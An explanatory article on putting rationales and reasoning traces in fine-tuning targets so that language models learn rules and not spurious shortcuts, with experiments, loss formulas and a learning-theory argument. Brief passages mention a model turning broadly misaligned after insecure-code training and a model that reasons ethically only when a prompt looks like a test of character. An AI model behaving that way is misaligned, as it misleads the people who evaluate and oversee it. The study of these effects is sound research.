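# Training models on stated reasoning so that they learn principles and not shortcuts

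## What does it mean to put reasoning in a training target?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model for a task by giving it example inputs, each paired with the text it should produce, called the training target. The simplest targets contain only a result, such as the label "offensive", the answer to a sum, or an assistant's refusal. A target with reasoning also includes the grounds for the result. These may be a rationale, which briefly explains why an answer or action is right, or a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which works towards the answer step by step.

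People have put reasoning in training targets for different reasons. Worked steps can help a model solve hard problems it otherwise couldn't, and users often want an explanation. The reason that matters most for safety is that a model trained only on right answers can learn any pattern that predicts them, including patterns that fail on unfamiliar inputs. People hope that a model that also has to give the reasons for its answers will learn the rule behind them.

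### Supervised fine-tuning

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to reproduce given targets token by token. For an input x and a target consisting of tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T, the training program computes a number called the loss:

L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1) ]

Each term in the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

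The formula does not depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities. Suppose that every offensive post in a training set mentions a username and no harmless post does. A model that recognises insults and gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 per post, and so does an equally confident model that only checks for an "@" sign. The loss does not favour either model, and the "@" sign is much easier to find. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) observes that when a crude rule usually gives the correct output, the loss provides little incentive to learn anything further.

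### Two shortcuts

The username example comes from a real experiment on an artificial dataset. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) assembled 500 offensive posts that all mentioned a username and 500 harmless posts that did not. After answer-only training (fine-tuning on labels with no reasons), GPT-3 labeled a post offensive for telling @AnonymousCookie how much the writer looked forward to a new Planet of the Apes film. The username is a spurious cue, meaning an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make it true. A shortcut is a rule the model learns from spurious cues, which works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

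Shortcuts also occur in training data where nobody planted them. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will wrongly predict entailment. McCoy and colleagues looked for this pattern in MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, and found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could fit them by keeping the overlap rule and adding an exception for "not".

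The researchers wrote a test called HANS to find out what models had learned, and filled it with sentence pairs on which word overlap misleads. BERT, a leading model of the time, scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test but 0% on HANS pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT probably had the grammar it needed, since other work had found that it could tell subjects from objects. It also did very well on HANS when the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data.

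Adding counterexamples can counter a shortcut, but somebody has to know the cue first. The added data may also teach the model a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues held some sentence types back from the added data, BERT got 0% on passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis, likely because most of the passives in the added pairs did not.

A cue in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. In MNLI, the word "never" is correlated with the label "contradiction", but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this correlation alone does not show whether a given model uses the cue. They had a language model edit out a suspected cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features they tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied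 on six.

Larger and newer models still learn shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama-2-7B on sentence pairs in which full word overlap always meant entailment, and its accuracy on the HANS counterexamples fell towards zero. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, taught OLMo-2 models facts from Wikipedia, using a fixed sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern, but only 40 to 51% with a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when key words in the familiar pattern were replaced with their opposites, even though this changed the sentence's meaning. The effect appeared in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, including those that had already had instruction training.

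Training on conduct can fail in the same way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret this as shortcut learning. In their account, every training example combined a task (writing vulnerable code) with a persona (someone hiding the vulnerability), so the weight updates captured both. Their mathematical version makes the simplifying assumption that each update splits cleanly into a task part and a persona part. But a comparison by Betley and colleagues supports the general idea. When they kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code's apparent purpose seems to have determined what the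 model carried over to other topics.

### Why ordinary test scores hide shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers normally split their data at random, train a model on one portion and test it on the other. This test is "in distribution" because the test items, though new to the model, come from the same source and have the same regularities. If offensive posts in the training data contain usernames, those in the test data do too, so a model using the "@" rule gets a perfect score.

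In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on a test set of pictures made the same way, so we can't tell from the score on that set which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned location.

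The pictures with moved shapes are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a way that matters to the test. A good out-of-distribution test breaks the link between a cue and the label while leaving the real task intact, but it detects only shortcuts that depend on that link. If the researchers had changed the sizes of the shapes but not their locations, the pixel-counting rule would have failed and the location rule would have passed. A high out-of-distribution score therefore rules out only the particular shortcuts that someone thought to test for.

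A low score can also mislead, because the new items may be harder. McCoy and colleagues checked this by giving HANS to crowd workers, who averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for people on MNLI. HANS is therefore harder, but the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). The models were nearly perfect when it was entailment and near zero when it was not, a gap that the overlap rule would produce but difficulty alone would not.

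### The same input with two targets

The table gives two inputs, each with an answer-only target and a target that contains a rationale. The inference example comes from Ludan and colleagues, and the refusal example is invented.

| Input | Answer-only target | Target with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Premise: "Children smiling and waving at camera". Hypothesis: "There are children present". Does the first entail the second? | True | The children must be present to see them smiling and waving. True |
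| An assistant that manages a firm's accounts has instructions to meet a savings goal. It finds that it could meet the goal by backdating an invoice. | I will not backdate the invoice. I will report that we are going to miss the goal. | Backdating the invoice would make the accounts false, and people who rely on them could not tell. A savings goal does not justify deceiving them. I will not backdate the invoice. I will report that we are going to miss the goal. |

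In each row, the input and the final answer or action are the same for both targets. The loss for the answer-only target covers a few tokens, which the model may be able to predict from a cue alone. The loss for the longer target also covers the explanation, so the model has to assign a high probability to those tokens too. After training, the model receives only the input and writes any reasons itself.

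The refusal also shows why answer-only targets give a model limited information about how to behave. "I will not backdate the invoice" is consistent with a rule against deceiving people, a rule against touching invoices, and a habit of refusing whenever a prompt describes a temptation. A target that includes the reasoning identifies which one the developer intended, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model learns that rule or only learns to write similar sentences.

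### From explanation datasets to constitutions

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) made an early large-scale attempt in *e-SNLI*. They paid more than 6,000 crowd workers to explain the labels in an existing inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and trained networks to produce the explanations along with the labels. They were partly motivated by shortcuts. A network that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not properly judge the pair, still used telltale words to get 66 of 100 labels right, but it gave only about 7 correct explanations. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, started from arithmetic. Their target for 29 + 57 writes out the column additions and the carried digit in a "scratchpad" before giving 86. They trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without the scratchpad failed completely, while those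 with it improved steadily with model size. The scratchpad was meant to give the model more computation, because a model does a fixed amount of work per token and a long sum needs more. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads preserve intermediate results for later steps but do not check that one step follows from another.

By 2025 the leading developers were selling reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Much of their training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and is rewarded for good results instead of copying a fixed text. Over the same period developers came to rely on a constitution or model spec, a written account of how a model should behave and, in some cases, why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It describes how Anthropic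 fine-tuned its Claude models on responses that explain the ethical reasons for a course of action, and on documents about Claude's constitution. This data is very different from e-SNLI because many of its dilemmas have no answer key, whereas a crowd worker explaining why a man leaning over a truck is touching it has a correct label to work from.

### Three claims to keep apart

Saying that reasoning "helps" can mean that it raises accuracy, reduces reliance on shortcuts, or makes a model act on principles. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

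The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test, and the answer varies with the task. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model to evaluate polynomials, a scratchpad raised its score from 31.8% to 50.7%. Camburu and colleagues added explanations to their inference network, and its label accuracy barely changed (83.96% with explanations, 84.01% without). Only about 35% of the network's explanations were correct when its label was correct, so a correct label doesn't show that the explanation is also correct.

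A model's reliance on shortcuts can change independently of its accuracy, so it has to be tested for directly. A reasoning trace might help a model with long calculations but leave it just as dependent on some cue in the question. A model that stops using a shortcut may well score lower on an in-distribution test, because the shortcut worked there. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) measured accuracy and robustness to spurious cues in six models. They found that the effect of rationales on ordinary test scores did not fully account for their effect on robustness.

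Showing that a model has learned principles takes more evidence than showing that it ignores a particular shortcut. A classifier can ignore usernames and still have no principles in any interesting sense. For an assistant, the evidence has to come from what it does in situations unlike its training examples, preferably ones where it can take actions and the wrong action would serve its assigned goal. Good answers to questions about ethics are not enough, because a model might have memorised the approved reasons without being influenced by them. Kutasov and colleagues raise this risk about training on a constitution. Well-argued refusals are not enough either if every test scenario resembles those in the training data. The model could have learned to produce ethical reasoning whenever a prompt looks like a test of character, but not when the same choice comes up during routine work.

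## How are targets with reasoning written and trained on?

Few datasets come with reasoning, so developers get it from people, a stronger model, or the model they are training. They then decide whether to put the reasoning before or after the answer, how much to weight each in the loss, and which examples to discard.

### Who writes the reasoning

Crowd workers wrote the e-SNLI explanations by hand, which is slow and expensive, and quality is hard to control. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found the misspelt sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times in a similar collection for CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. When 20 crowd workers ranked explanations of the same correct answers, they were 74% more likely to prefer a model's explanations to the human ones. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get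 from people, and didn't claim that their model reasoned at a human level.

A stronger model can write rationales more cheaply. Training a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write rationales for four datasets, then used these to train T5 models, the smallest with 220 million parameters. On ANLI, a difficult inference dataset, PaLM's rationales raised the smallest student's accuracy by 6.0 points over answer-only training, and rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model raised it by 4.6. On arithmetic word problems, the gains were 2.9 and 0.4 points, so rationales from a weaker model may help very little on some tasks.

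The model can also write its own training data. The best-known early method is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which works as a loop:

1. Show the model ten questions with worked reasoning, then have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in the training set.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the right answer marked in the prompt as a hint. Keep the new rationale if it reaches that answer.
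4. Remove the hints from the prompts and fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Without step 3, the model stops improving because it never trains on questions it can't already answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 60.0% after answer-only training, 68.8% after the loop without hints and 72.5% after the loop with hints. Hints also sped up learning in arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. They barely helped on grade-school word problems, where accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them.

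The loop never checks the reasoning. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and step 2 keeps the reasoning it wrote for those guesses. GPT-J was asked where a small dog is likely to be barking when a squirrel has run home. It wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" and correctly concluded that the answer was a tree. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts instead of using hints produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

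### Traces written with the answer in view

When a model solves a question x, it draws its reasoning r from a distribution p(r | x). If it is given the right answer y as a hint, it draws from p(r | x, y) instead. The two distributions can be very different. Somebody who doesn't know the answer has to try approaches, check them and abandon some, while somebody who knows it can write a tidy argument that ends at the right answer. That argument may be an after-the-fact justification, and a student model that learns to write such arguments won't have an answer to work towards when it is given a new question.

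Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writing. At each token of a trace they computed the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy, H) with and without the answer in the prompt, and averaged the difference over the T tokens:

A = (1/T) Σₜ [ H(next token | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(next token | x, y, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) ]

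A high value means that knowing the answer made the next word much easier to choose throughout the trace. Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to mention the answer removed the answer's words from the trace but increased A. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid it. *SkillFactory* (2025) uses an instruction of this kind, telling the model never to mention the hint, and discards any response containing the word "hint". Peng and colleagues got better results by having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, and then expand it. Students trained on a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than students trained on traces with a concealed answer.

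Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest measurement of the damage done by showing a model the answer before it writes its reasoning, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, write two traces for each of 935 maths problems. For one it saw only the problem, and for the other it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces that reached the right answer, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, almost exactly the original model's score, and the copy trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

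Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the answer was still visible but the instruction was to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Stating the answer early appears to be a cause. The answer appeared in the first fifth of 47.4% of traces written with it visible, compared with 26.6% of traces written without it. A student trained only on the traces with an early answer scored 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each of those traces and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%.

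This doesn't mean STaR was wrong to use hints. Lee and colleagues also tested its method of giving hints only on failed problems. This lowered scores by 4.0 points, but they found no drop on multiple-choice tests, the format in which hints had helped GPT-J most. Qwen3-8B also had very little room to improve. A weaker model that started at 79.6% reached 82.4% when trained on traces written with the answer visible, and 89.7% when trained on traces written without it. Training with hints therefore improved the weaker model, but by much less than training without them.

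A hint can also serve only as temporary help. In reinforcement learning, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model rationales as hints after failed attempts but never trains it directly on their wording, partly to stop it memorising them.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

A model writes from left to right, so the order of the parts determines which can influence which. For a rationale r and an answer a, the two orders correspond to two ways of factoring the same joint probability:

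- rationale first: p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)
- answer first: p(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

When the rationale comes before the answer in the target, the answer can depend on what the model has just written. If the answer comes first, the explanation can't change it, but training on the explanation can still affect later answers. Both parts of the target adjust the same weights, so learning to explain that friction is higher on rough surfaces may change how the model represents friction, and therefore which option it picks on the next question.

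Training a model to give the label first and the rationale after it sometimes works better than the reverse. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) trained three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using rationales from a larger model. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% without rationales, 67.2% with the rationale before the label and 70.9% with it after. The ranking was the same for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The label-first models also didn't need to write a rationale at test time. Shuffling the words of the training rationales barely affected them but badly hurt the rationale-first models, which learned to write gibberish and base their answers on it.

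These small models answered questions that need a fact or an association but little calculation. A model of that size may write a poor rationale that leads it to a wrong answer, so the answer is safer if it doesn't depend on the rationale. Long addition is different, because a model that gives the sum first can't use the carried digits in its scratchpad. Ross and colleagues, who worked with inference and commonsense questions, put the label first because earlier fine-tuning work had found that this order gave better results.

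*Post-Reasoning* (2026) uses targets that give the answer and then a justification, but leaves the answer tokens out of the loss. The model therefore trains only on justifying answers it has been given. Any improvement in its own answers has to come indirectly, through the weights that answering and justifying share.

Putting the rationale before the answer lets the answer depend on it but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tested this in a medical model distilled on reasoning traces by measuring, before the model wrote anything, the probability it gave to the answer it eventually chose. This probability averaged 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 after, and the distilled model also settled on its answer slightly later in the trace. The distilled model was therefore not simply picking an answer and then justifying it. But with four options, 0.64 is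 still a strong preference before any reasoning.

### How much the answer counts in the loss

Suppose a target has a 29-token rationale and a one-token label. Training programs usually average the loss over tokens, which gives the label 1/30 of the weight. Say the model currently gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and each rationale token a probability of 0.37. Raising the label to 0.99 would lower the average loss by 0.023. Raising every rationale token from 0.37 to 0.38 would lower it by 0.026, so a tiny improvement in predicting the wording reduces the loss slightly more than a large improvement in predicting the label. Summing the losses instead of averaging them doesn't help, since the label is still one of thirty terms.

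If the rationale comes first and determines the label, the label is easy to predict and its small weight may do little harm. The small weight is a bigger problem when the label comes first, because the model then has to predict the label from the input alone.

One remedy is to compute two losses. Hsieh and colleagues turned each example into two tasks, with a prefix on the input to indicate whether the model should produce the label or the rationale, and minimised

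L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where λ sets the importance of the rationale. If each loss averages over its own tokens and λ is 1, the one-token label counts as much as the entire rationale. At test time the model can give the label alone. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest student, in percent.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
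| Rationale and label in one sequence | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate losses | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, training on rationales didn't help, or slightly hurt, until the researchers gave the rationale and the answer separate losses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss weighting, though, because the student trained on a single sequence had to write a rationale before it could answer, while the other student answered directly. Some of the gap may come from this difference in order.

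A simpler remedy is to mix in answer-only copies of the same examples. Ross and colleagues did this, making 2n training inputs from n items. In early trials, it gave better accuracy and robustness than the n longer targets alone, and they suspected that without the copies the models were overfitting to writing rationales. How much the copies raise the label's weight depends on how the program averages the loss. In the 29-token example, the weight rises from 3% to about 52% if the program averages within each target and then across targets. If it pools all the tokens, the weight rises to only about 6%, because two of the 31 tokens are now labels.

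### Which traces to keep

The usual filter keeps a trace if its final answer is right, so it works only where there is an answer key. Even then, it accepts traces that differ greatly in how useful they are for training, as Lee and colleagues show with traces written with and without the answer visible. In programming, too, solutions that passed all their tests made worse training data if the model that wrote them had seen a reference solution.

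Some correct traces contain a good solution and then keep going. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used another model as an editor to find the point at which a maths trace had adequately supported its answer and delete the reasoning after it, without rewriting anything. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 41.1% on three maths tests after training on a set of DeepSeek traces and 49.8% after training on the edited versions. To test whether shorter traces alone explained the gain, they compared cuts made by a small model trained to imitate the editor with random cuts that removed about as much text on average. Training on the small model's cuts gave 49.3%, while training on the random cuts gave 29.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already scored above 80%, gained only about two points from the editor's cuts.

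Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, kept the beginning and end of each trace and dropped roughly 20% of the tokens in between. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 75.19% on three reasoning tests after training on the shortened traces and 73.51% after training on full ones. For Qwen3-8B, trained on a larger dataset, the scores were 67.50% and 65.78%. Both models scored lower when trained on only the end of each trace than on the full trace. Most of the larger model's gain came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, so the result is stronger evidence that the model didn't need the middle than that the middle was harmful. How the traces are shortened matters a good deal, since choosing steps at random lowered the score to 70.92% and having a language model compress the traces lowered it to 60.08%.

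Filtering out traces with wrong answers can also discard useful training data. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The full set worked better, and the paper found that the model still learned from the wrong traces how to break problems down, check intermediate steps and correct itself. The filter had removed a disproportionate number of long, exploratory traces on hard problems. But the full set was also more than twice as large, which could explain some of its advantage.

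### Fine-tuning a reasoning model on data without traces

Many companies adapt an existing reasoning model to their own data, which typically contains questions and responses but no reasoning traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested what this does to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on chemistry questions whose responses gave a short explanation and then the answer, with nothing in the separate block where these models normally reason. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model 256 questions from each of three tests and recorded its accuracy and how often it wrote a complete, non-empty trace.

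In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry questions with a valid trace fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50 and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. The models could still imitate the short explanations in the visible response, but they had stopped reasoning in the trace, where they had originally learned to do it. Under its default data format, Qwen3-8B also lost traces on grade-school maths, which it wasn't training on. It produced a valid trace for 60% of those problems, and its accuracy was 80% overall but 98% on the problems with a valid trace. That gap suggests that it could still reason well but had become less likely to, although the problems on which it kept reasoning may have been easier.

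Much of this happens because a model trained on targets with an empty reasoning block lowers its loss by learning to leave the block empty. Omitting the block isn't generally safer. It reduced Llama-R1-8B to 0% valid traces on chemistry, compared with 71% with an empty block, and both formats reduced Qwen3-8B to 0%. Twist and colleagues kept the empty block in the data but excluded it from the loss, so the model trained only on the response. This preserved far more traces in three of the four models, without anyone writing new ones.

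They also tried filling the empty block with traces from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. Llama-R1-8B still produced valid traces on nearly every question in all three tests, but Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 69% when the researchers just excluded the empty block. Most of its failures there were traces that began normally but never ended.

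## Why would stated reasoning teach the rule instead of the shortcut?

People often learn more when they have to explain what they are studying, which gives some reason to expect the same of models. Reasoning traces should also help statistically, because they let a learner reject rules that fit the answers but would have led to different reasoning.

### What explaining does for people

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, gave 150 people pictures of eight alien robots to study, four labelled "glorps" and four labelled "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape gave an easy rule that was right 75% of the time. A rule that was harder to spot fit all eight robots. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' feet were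 flat. Half the participants had to explain why each robot might belong to its category, and half had to describe it. Both groups spent 50 seconds on each robot.

Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Most describers relied on body shape even though they had mentioned the feet more often than the explainers had, so noticing the right feature was evidently not enough. The explainers were more likely to describe the feet in general terms, such as "pointy", that could apply to several robots, but they remembered most of the individual robots less well than the describers did.

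A request for an explanation might hint that there is a rule to find. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in advance that they would have to categorise new robots, and compared explaining with thinking aloud. Of the 120 people who explained, 48 reported the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud. Williams and Lombrozo propose that an explanation presents a case as an instance of a general pattern, so people trying to explain several cases look for a pattern that covers them all. A later experiment, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, separated coming up with the right hypothesis from judging it against the evidence, and found that explaining helps people come up with it.

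The same tendency can do harm. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had people sort ten vehicles into two categories while either explaining or thinking aloud. Each vehicle had a unique colour, so people could get a perfect score by memorising colours. Each also had a feature that suggested a hot or a cold climate, such as heavy insulation. When climate predicted the category perfectly, explaining made no clear difference to how fast people learned. When two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. In a second experiment, about which people donate to charity, explainers again did worse when the patterns had exceptions. The gap was clearest on the exceptions and lasted through all five rounds. A model that learns from explanations might likewise apply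 a stated principle too broadly, though these experiments can't show that it would.

The analogy with models is loose in other ways. The participants came up with their own explanations, while a model in supervised fine-tuning usually copies someone else's. The easy rule about robots' bodies also had two visible exceptions, which gave people a reason to look for a better one. If every glorp had been square, body shape would have fit every case, as the feet did, and people looking for the broadest pattern would have had no reason to prefer the feet. A spurious cue that fits every example, like the usernames in the offensive posts, is therefore harder to overcome than one with exceptions.

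### How traces eliminate wrong rules

The statistical argument doesn't require a learner to look for patterns at all. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, start from a set H of rules that a learner might adopt. Each rule h takes an input and produces both an answer and a trace. One rule in the set, h*, is the true rule that produced the training data. For inputs from a given source, they define two kinds of error:

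- Output error is the probability that h gives a different answer from h*.
- Trace error is the probability that h gives a different answer or a different trace.

Training on traces tries to reduce trace error, but users normally care about output error. Output error can never be the larger of the two, so a learner that gets the traces right also gets the answers right. That fact alone doesn't show that traces make learning faster. For that, Altabaa and colleagues need to know how often a rule with bad answers would also give itself away in its traces. They measure this for a single rule h with

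I(h*, h) = −ln P[h and h* give the same trace and the same answer]

I(h*, h) is about 0.01 if h matches h* on 99% of inputs, ln 2 (about 0.69) if it matches on half of them, and infinite if it never matches. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all rules in H whose output error is above ε, so it is the value for the bad rule that is hardest to tell from the true one.

Their basic theorem covers a finite set H and a learner that picks any rule that reproduces every training trace and answer. If the number of independent training examples m is at least

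m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule has an output error of at most ε. The proof is short:

1. Take any bad rule, meaning one with output error above ε. By the definition of I(ε), the probability that it matches h* on a random example is at most e^(−I(ε)).
2. The examples are independent, so the probability that it matches on all m of them is at most e^(−m·I(ε)).
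3. There are at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of them matches on every example is therefore at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)).
4. This is no more than δ when m·I(ε) ≥ ln|H| + ln(1/δ), which rearranges to the formula. If no bad rule fits the data, any rule the learner picks is a good one, and it always has at least one to pick because h* fits.

The same proof works for answer-only training. A bad rule gives the right answer to a random example with probability below 1 − ε, which is at most e^(−ε), so ε replaces I(ε) in the formula. Matching both the trace and the answer can't be more likely than matching the answer alone, so I(ε) is at least ε. As long as the true rule is in H, the number of examples the formula gives is therefore never higher with traces than without them.

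### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, the tolerated output error is 1%, and the learner should succeed with 95% probability (δ = 0.05). The numerator is ln 1,000 + ln 20, or about 9.903. With answers alone, the learner needs 9.903 / 0.01, or 991 examples after rounding up. Now suppose the examples also include traces, and every bad rule matches both the true trace and the answer on at most half of the inputs. Then I(ε) is at least 0.693, and the learner needs at most 9.903 / 0.693, or 15 examples after rounding up.

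A direct count confirms the second figure. Each example eliminates a given bad rule with probability at least one half, so the expected number of bad rules left after 15 examples is at most 1,000 / 2^15, or about 0.03.

Both numbers are sufficient sample sizes, and a learner may need fewer examples, but loose bounds don't fully explain the gap. A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 5% chance of getting all 298 answer-only examples right, so no learner can reliably rule it out with many fewer. A rule that matches the true trace half the time has about a 6% chance of matching the traces in all four examples.

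This argument depends entirely on the assumption that bad rules match on at most half of the inputs, which may be far too generous or too strict for a real task. Altabaa and colleagues calculated the CoT information for two small artificial tasks. The first used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. The trace was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that a learner would need about 600 times fewer examples with traces, and in simulations it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer. Most of the information came from the early part of the trace.

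The second task was closer to how a language model writes. A rule produced 16 bits one after another, each depending on the previous eight, and the last bit was the answer. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the simulations gave about fivefold. Traces helped with both tasks, but the benefit differed by a factor of about a hundred.

Traces sometimes provide no benefit. If H contains every combination of a way to write traces and a way to choose answers, a bad way of choosing answers can be paired with perfect traces, so only the answers can show that it is bad. At the other extreme, if each trace spells out the whole rule, a single example is enough to learn it.

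### A cue that always predicts the answer

An insult detector and a model that looks for an "@" sign give the same answer on every training post in the username dataset, so no number of answer-only examples from it can distinguish them. The basic theorem doesn't rule out the "@" shortcut, because it limits the learner's error only on inputs from the same source as the training data, and the shortcut makes no errors on those.

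An appendix to the paper by Altabaa and colleagues extends the theorem to test inputs from a different source. A bad rule is now one whose output error is above ε on the test inputs, but its chance of matching h* is still calculated on the training inputs:

I(train → test) = the smallest value of −ln P[same trace and same answer on a training input], among rules with output error above ε on test inputs

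The same proof applies, and the number of examples is again (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) divided by this quantity. When the learner sees only answers, the username rule matches on every training post, so the quantity is −ln 1 = 0 and the formula gives no finite number of examples. With traces, the quantity can be well above zero, but this isn't guaranteed, because the earlier result that I(ε) is at least ε need not hold when the inputs come from a new source.

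To apply the appendix to the username dataset, suppose each training trace records whether the post insults anyone and quotes the insult if it does. The test posts mention usernames at random.

| Rule | Matches training answers | Matches training traces | Accurate on test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for insults and reports what it finds | Always | Always | Yes |
| Looks for "@" and gives the username as the reason | Always | Never | No |
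| Reports insults correctly but answers by looking for "@" | Always | Always | No |

A single reasoning trace eliminates the rule whose stated reason is the username. If H contains 1,000 rules and every bad one matches at most half of the training traces, 15 examples with traces are again enough, whereas no number of examples with only answers would have been.

That calculation leaves out the rule that reports insults correctly but doesn't use the report to choose its answer. If H contains such a rule, I(train → test) is zero even with traces, and the theorem gives no protection. The argument therefore depends on a model's stated reasons affecting its answer, but models can write sound reasoning without using it.

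When the trace records the computation, a learner can generalise from it well beyond the training data. If two automata behave differently, they must make different moves from some state on some symbol, and a trace that passes through that state on that symbol reveals the difference. Suppose there are two symbols, the true automaton can reach each of its relevant states within three moves, and the training strings are random and long enough. Then at least one training string in 16 exposes any given wrong move. This holds however long the test strings are, so a learner can identify the automaton from short strings and apply it to long ones. In simulations with training strings of five symbols, the CoT information stayed fairly high when the test strings were longer.

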